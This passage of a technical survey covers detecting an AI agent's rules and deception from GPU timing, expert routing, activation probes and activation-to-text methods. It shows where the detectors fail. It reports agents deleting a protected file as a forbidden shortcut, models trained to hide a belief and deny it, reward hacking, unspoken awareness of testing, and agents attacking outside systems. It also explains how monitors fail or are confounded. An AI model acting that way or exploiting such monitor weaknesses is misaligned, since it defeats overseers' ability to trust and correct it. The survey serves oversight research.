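In the *PolicySniff* experiments, Fu and colleagues tested whether a program running on the same GPU as an agent could detect which of two rules was in the agent's prompt, without seeing the prompt or the agent's answers. They imagined an agent that can delete files, send out data or change a company's live systems. One rule tells it to ask a person for approval before it acts, and the other tells it to act first.

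The two rules were designed to be as similar as possible. They had the same number of tokens, and both mentioned asking and acting, but in opposite orders. The server processed the rule in advance and stored the results in the KV cache, so during the measurement the model read only the task description, which was identical under both rules.

The rule could still affect the computation, because each token of the task description attends to the cached rule, which can change which experts that token uses. The software ran each expert separately, so using more distinct experts took longer. The other program detected the extra time as delays in its own work on the GPU. In all 24 tasks in one set, the rule that caused the model to use more distinct experts also made it take longer.

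The main study used one MoE model and 120 scenarios involving six kinds of action, such as deleting files and handling passwords. Each scenario had five versions, which varied details such as whether someone had approved the action or revoked the approval. Fu and colleagues chose their method of analysis before making the recordings, and committed to their predictions before looking at the correct answers. For actions that nobody had approved, they identified the rule with a balanced accuracy of 94.17%, where guessing would give 50%. Across all five versions, they got 1,093 of 1,200 decisions right.

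The timing contained information about the rule that was missing from the agent's decision. On many tasks, both rules led to the same decision. For example, if a file's owner had clearly approved its deletion, the agent might delete it under either rule. On such tasks the predictions were still right 88.82% of the time, compared with 91.98% on tasks where the decisions differed.

In another control, the researchers removed the rule from the model's prompt. The model proposed an action in the same way every time, and a separate program then applied the rule. The whole system still made the right decision in all 48 tests, but the classifier could no longer identify which rule applied. It made a prediction in 79.17% of cases and was right in 47.37% of those, about the same as guessing. It had scored 95.83% in the comparison that kept the rule in the prompt. This is good evidence that the signal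 came from the model processing the rule.

The conditions strongly favored the observer, who knew both candidate rules, the exact task and the order of the requests. The observer could also run the same model with each rule on the same GPU beforehand to learn how long each task took. The agent handled one request at a time, and no other customer used that part of the GPU. The measurement was also easy to notice because it raised the median time per request from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds. When the researchers measured less intrusively, requests took 3.8 seconds, but accuracy fell to 62.5%.

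Fu and colleagues come closer than *RouteScan* to the matched comparison that a study of intent needs:

| What a study should hold fixed | *RouteScan* | *PolicySniff* |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Partly, since changing a keyword can change the subject | Yes, the task is identical |
| Length | Mostly, by using matched pairs and shares of the work | Yes, the rules have the same number of tokens |
| Wording | Yes, except for the keywords | Nearly, since the rules use much the same words in a different order |
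| Output | No | Yes, for 340 of the 1,200 decisions |

A useful control would compare two wordings of the same rule, because any change to the cached text can alter the hidden states, even if the meaning stays the same. If the observer could distinguish "ask before you act" from "do not act until you have asked" as easily as two rules with different meanings, the timing would reveal which text was in the prompt, but not what the rule required.

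Even with that control, the experiment would still be trying to detect a rule that the researchers had assigned. One agent may follow a rule because training has made it obedient, while another may follow it for now while looking for a way around it. If the two agents had different weights, an experiment would have to give them the same prompt and see whether the timing differed. Fu and colleagues instead gave one model two different prompts.

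A related experiment came somewhat closer to studying a model's conduct. In it, gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model, worked on programming tasks with an obstacle that it could get past by deleting a protected file or by taking a slower, safe route. Some prompts told the agent to ask for confirmation, and others contained an irrelevant instruction of the same length. The agent took the forbidden shortcut in 43% to 94% of runs with the irrelevant instruction, depending on the type of task, and in 0% to 17% of runs with the confirmation rule.

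The software recorded which experts the model used as it read the message about the obstacle, before it decided what to do. A classifier identified the instruction from these records with 98.33% accuracy. Message length alone gave 59.03%, and a test with randomly shuffled labels gave 50.28%.

This classifier, too, identified the prompt. In one type of task with the irrelevant instruction, the agent took the shortcut in 45.83% of runs. Comparing the routing in those runs with the routing in the rest would reveal more about the model's own choices, because the instruction was the same in both groups and the classifier could not succeed just by recognizing it. The comparison would still not show why the agent took the shortcut, and the tasks would differ in other ways.

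### How many alarms would be correct

Most of these studies tested their detectors on data in which the target was common. In real use the target might be very rare, and most alarms could then be false, as in the earlier example of detecting lies from their length.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a detector catches 95% of bad cases and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and one case in 10,000 is bad. Among a million cases there are 100 bad ones, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 999,900 harmless cases, or 49,995. The share of alarms that are correct is

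95 / (95 + 49,995) ≈ 0.19%

or about one in 527. In general, if *d* is the detection rate, *f* the rate of false alarms and *p* the share of cases that are bad, the share of correct alarms is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

For half the alarms to be correct in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.0095%, or roughly one in 10,500.

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common the target activity is. Training is a common use of GPUs. If it made up a tenth of the work in a data center, about 78% of alarms would be correct at the error rates Rahman and Tajdari measured. If only one case in 10,000 were training, the same error rates would give 0.32%. False alarms also increase with the number of GPUs. If 10,000 GPUs each produced one every 8.8 hours, as Kimpson's did, the operator would receive more than 1,100 an hour. Kimpson's rate is very uncertain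 because it comes from a single alarm.

Checking the same case twice helps only if the errors are independent. In the hypothetical example, requiring two independent checks to both raise an alarm would cut the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.25%, and about 3.5% of the remaining alarms would be correct. Random noise in a power reading may well differ the second time. But a detector that flags a harmless prompt because it contains the word "kill" will probably flag it every time.

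A detector whose alarms are mostly false can still help an overseer decide where to look. In the hypothetical example, an overseer who examined only the flagged cases would find 95% of the bad ones while checking about 5% of the total. But an auditor using *RouteScan* would presumably have to read the prompt to check a flagged case, which the method is meant to avoid. At these rates, the auditor would read almost 50,000 harmless prompts in every million requests.

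Showing that a detector has a very low false alarm rate also takes a lot of data. If it raises no false alarms in *n* independent tests, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, the usual limit at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, researchers need about 30,000 harmless cases without a false alarm. Paul and Zuzak's figures imply that they had more than enough, with about 68,000 ordinary inputs and no false alarms. If those tests were independent, the true rate was probably below one in 22,000. Even if only one input in 10,000 were adversarial, around 70% or more of their alarms would be correct, at least under the same laboratory conditions. The main *PolicySniff* study covered 1,200 decisions, far too few to establish such a low rate, and 107 of its predictions were wrong.

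## Reading a model's internal values instead of its trace

Data-oblivious code keeps secrets out of the trace but leaves them in memory. When the shop's chatbot calls the phone waterproof, each activation used to produce that answer is briefly stored as an ordinary number, which software with access to the model can copy. A person with that access can use Premise 4 to know where to look.

A fixed shape makes activations easier to study. In Llama-3.2-1B, layer 8 produces a hidden state of 2,048 numbers for every token, and the same calculation always produces the 700th number. A researcher can collect that number from a thousand runs and compare the values directly. Designs that make traces more informative also leave some activations missing. In an early-exit network, some runs stop before reaching a given layer, and in an MoE model, each expert has activations only for the tokens routed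 to it.

### Linear probes

The simplest tool for reading activations is a linear probe, which gives each number in a hidden state *h* a weight and adds up the results:

*s* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*h*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*d*</sub>*h*<sub>*d*</sub> + *b*

The probability of a lie is then

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>)

With the three activations 2, −1 and 0.5, the weights 0.8, 0.3 and −1, and *b* = −0.2, the score is 0.6 and the probability about 0.65.

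To find the weights, researchers collect hidden states from honest and deceptive answers, label them *y* = 0 and *y* = 1, and choose the *w* and *b* that minimize the average of

−*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)

Researchers train the probe to give lies a high probability and honest answers a low one, without changing the model itself. They then test the probe on examples they left out of the training. Running it takes very little compute. In Llama-3.2-1B, a probe on one layer needs 2,048 multiply-adds per token, while scoring the vocabulary takes 128,256 times as many.

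In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe of this kind to detect strategic deception. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) describe the method and rebuild the probe in *Did you lie?*. Each training example is a simple fact placed after one of two system prompts, which tell the model either to be honest or to deceive. The same facts appear under both prompts, so the probe can't succeed by learning their wording, but it could learn to recognize the instruction. For a new answer, the probe averages its scores over all the tokens and flags the answer if the average is above a threshold that only 1% of ordinary answers should exceed.

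Goldowsky-Dill's group reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at that threshold. Cooney and colleagues found that the published code had set the threshold using individual token scores rather than each answer's average score. When they corrected this, the detection rate on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. Goldowsky-Dill's group had warned that small changes, such as using a different layer, could greatly alter the result.

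Boxo and colleagues trained probes to detect deception in arguments that models had written. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but were 70% to 80% accurate on models with more than 7 billion and over 90% accurate on versions trained to reason. To find other sets of weights that would work, they repeatedly removed from the activations whatever the last probe had used and trained a new one. They found about 20 sets in a small model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. A probe could rely on any of these, and some may reflect things that merely accompany deception in the training examples.

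### Unfamiliar lies

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In one test, the true answers followed an ordinary system prompt and the false ones followed the character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by telling the prompts apart. In a second test, both answers followed the character's prompt.

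A third test set truth against obedience. For example, it asked the model for 7 + 6 in square brackets, then offered the probe a right answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", and a wrong answer in the right ones, "[11]". These are the AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B, where 0.5 is chance and a lower figure means the probe tended to rank the false answers as more truthful:

| Probe | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
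|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's, trained on facts | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Did-You-Lie, from Cooney's group | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat, trained on paired answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on the third test. They had apparently learned to detect disobedience, which often accompanies dishonesty in their training data. The new probe's training data include questions where the prompt demands the wrong answer, so its perfect score on that test is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, but other sources of confusion probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe was almost perfect on the third test and two similar ones, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

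von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model would say as an ordinary assistant, even when it is playing a part. They chose this definition because a false statement can harm a user whatever the reason for it. But Gupta's group, which wants detectors to ignore an actor rehearsing a liar's lines, would count many of the new probe's successes as false alarms. The probe is good at detecting falsehoods that the model could recognize, whether or not the model means to mislead anyone.

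Cooney's group looked at lies that come from training instead of a prompt. They trained 13 models to hide something. One kind had learned to believe that every user was female. It used feminine forms when translating a user's sentence into French, but if the user asked, it denied knowing their gender. The group kept only examples in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They then compared detectors on these models and on models prompted to lie about trivia:

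| Detector | Median balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Median balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

If the false-alarm rate stayed at 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean catching only about 5% of the lies. Goldowsky-Dill's probe still had an AUROC of 0.75, so its scores contained some information about the trained lies, but a threshold based on ordinary answers detected them barely better than chance.

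The Did-You-Lie probe reads the model's activations while the model answers yes or no to a follow-up question about whether it lied. When the group used prompts instead of training to produce the same hidden belief about gender, the probe reached 0.85, so the training may have changed whatever the probe relied on.

A language model that read the written reasoning scored highest on the trained lies, at 0.82, partly because the group had selected examples whose reasoning revealed the belief. This problem is hard to avoid because testing a lie detector requires knowing what the model believes, so researchers can test only on lies they can detect in some other way. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors may be useful as one of several auditing tools but cannot support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs.

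### What activations add to the text

An overseer who can read a model's answer may not need to see inside the model to detect a lie. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much further access helps, using four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They first gave detectors only the question and reply, then added a summary of the model's token probabilities, and then added hidden states, starting near the output. The lies were false answers about statements the model otherwise judged correctly. A prompt had called for these false answers, and the detectors did not see it.

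The first hidden layer raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With one hidden layer, detectors reached 0.92 from 100 training examples and 0.98 from 3,000, compared with 0.90 from 3,000 examples and no hidden layers. Full access helped much more on Mistral than on Gemma, because text alone gave 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma.

This study did not include access to traces. But the trace of a dense model without software shortcuts adds no information beyond the prompt and reply, so it could not have provided any gain that came from reading a hidden layer.

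On new kinds of lies, however, the average AUROC of even the detectors with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one test, models chose wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, but answered the same questions differently under neutral conditions. The detectors were close to chance on two of these models. More access sometimes made detectors worse at catching new kinds of lies, perhaps because they learned details specific to the lies in their training data. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes a similar weakness in linear probes, which often fail when a statement changes from affirmative to negated.

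Although a fixed shape ensures that the same calculation produces a given activation each time, the activation's meaning may vary. Von Klinski's group cites earlier findings that a model's representation of truth depends on context and can change substantially during a conversation.

### Routing and hallucinations

An MoE model provides both kinds of evidence, because researchers with access can record its routing and its hidden states. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) presents InnerExpert, which combines the two to detect hallucinations, plausible statements that are false or unsupported. InnerExpert scores every token and flags an answer if any token scores high enough.

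Fonseca's group had two MoE models answer news questions from 2024 and 2025. A separate language model compared the answers with reference material and marked the false parts, and the group trained classifiers on those labels. They tested the classifiers on questions from the first half of 2026 and on four other collections. The table shows average AUROCs for whole answers:

| Signal | OLMoE-1B-7B | Gemma-4-26B |
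|---|---|---|
| Expert entropy | 0.613 | 0.884 |
| How evenly the model used its experts | 0.599 | 0.824 |
| The router's uncertainty | 0.565 | 0.327 |
| Hidden states | 0.817 | 0.722 |
| Attention | 0.748 | 0.799 |
| All signals, with the best classifier | 0.882 | 0.912 |

The best single signal came from routing on Gemma and from hidden states on OLMoE. The comparison doesn't show how much routing adds to the combination, because it doesn't include a classifier trained on the ordinary signals alone. The nearest substitute is HaluNet, an earlier detector that uses hidden states and token probabilities but no routing. HaluNet scored 0.851 on OLMoE and 0.901 on Gemma. InnerExpert scored 0.031 and 0.011 higher, but the two detectors also differ in other ways. InnerExpert roughly triples generation time, although it needs only one answer, while some rival methods generate several and compare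 them.

A hardware observer could not reproduce most of these signals. Two of the six routing signals require the experts' outputs, and one requires the router's probabilities for all the experts. The other three depend on how often the model used each expert, weighted by the router's probabilities. Someone who saw only which experts ran could not apply that weighting.

InnerExpert is also designed to detect uncertainty rather than deception. The model probably made up most of its wrong answers to recent news questions because it did not know the right ones. A model that knows Canberra is the capital of Australia but says Sydney may be quite certain about both the correct answer and the reply it gives.

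### Turning activations into text

A probe answers one question, which researchers must choose in advance. A more recent approach translates activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first learns to turn an activation vector *h* into a written description. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers:

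*h* → description → *ĥ*

The researchers train both copies to make *ĥ* as close as possible to *h*. A description that leaves out something important should make the reconstruction worse. But the training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a description could help the second copy and still mislead a human reader.

Anthropic used this method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such findings with other methods, such as varying the prompt. In a separate test, AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and those with the descriptions did better.

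The Jacobian lens is a simpler tool for the same purpose. It applies one linear map to the activations at each layer to read out the concepts the model represents there. For example, a model asked for the capital of the country containing Mount Fuji might represent "Japan" before it writes "Tokyo". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary results from an improved version that finds such intermediate steps more reliably.

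Probes may work better on a narrower target than deception, such as cheating to get credit for a task, because researchers can often check whether an agent cheated without first settling what it believed. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat in this way, and probes that detect the cheating as it happens.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to fully explain neural networks to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. The team now focuses on detecting misalignment that models do not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behavior, such as attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigations of such incidents often depend on what was happening inside the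 model when it acted.

The work has become more urgent because models' written reasoning reveals less than it used to. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

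### Reasons to prefer a trace

Detailed traces can reveal users' text, as raw activations do. Nuriyev and Kulp recovered most of the text from expert choices alone. Using traces instead of values therefore doesn't guarantee privacy, which matters for *RouteScan* because it is meant for auditors who may not read users' text. A probe's score reveals much less, and an operator could calculate it internally and share only that with the auditor. If the score has 16 bits, the auditor learns at most 16 bits about each answer.

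Goyal and colleagues explain that companies also resist giving auditors access to their models because of trade secrets and private data. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. A dense model's trace would be safer to share because it does not reveal the weights, but for the same reason auditors can't use it to tell whether the model is honest.

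Traces have a stronger advantage when the two sides distrust each other, because an operator could supply activations from a different run. Goyal's group tested a simple version of this problem with 1,500 small classifiers, whose developer sometimes passed off the response to one input as the response to another. A detector given only the final yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance. Access to all the internal layers raised the average AUROC to only about 0.69, although the score was higher with more data.

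An inspector could use a current probe on a GPU's power cable to check what the chip was doing without relying on the operator's files. Kimpson's detector, which flags work when the GPU's current differs from normal, shows how this might be done. Such a check could support or contradict the operator's account, but it would reveal little about why a model gave a particular answer.

In many other cases, a person who can collect a good trace can also read the model's internal values. Nuriyev and Kulp, Tan's group and Du's group all used routing records from the software running the model, and that software also holds the model's hidden states. An overseer with that access has little reason to keep the routing records and discard the hidden states.

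Enclaves are an exception, because they can prevent the operator from reading a program's memory while still exposing some of its memory accesses. An observer on the network or at the power cable may also be unable to read the values. Such an observer usually records much less information, and making a physical recording more detailed brings it closer to reading the values. Alhalawani's group recovered words from electromagnetic emissions by estimating the hidden state, so their probe was a slow and imprecise way of reading activations. It would also expose user text that an auditor concerned about privacy had hoped to avoid seeing.
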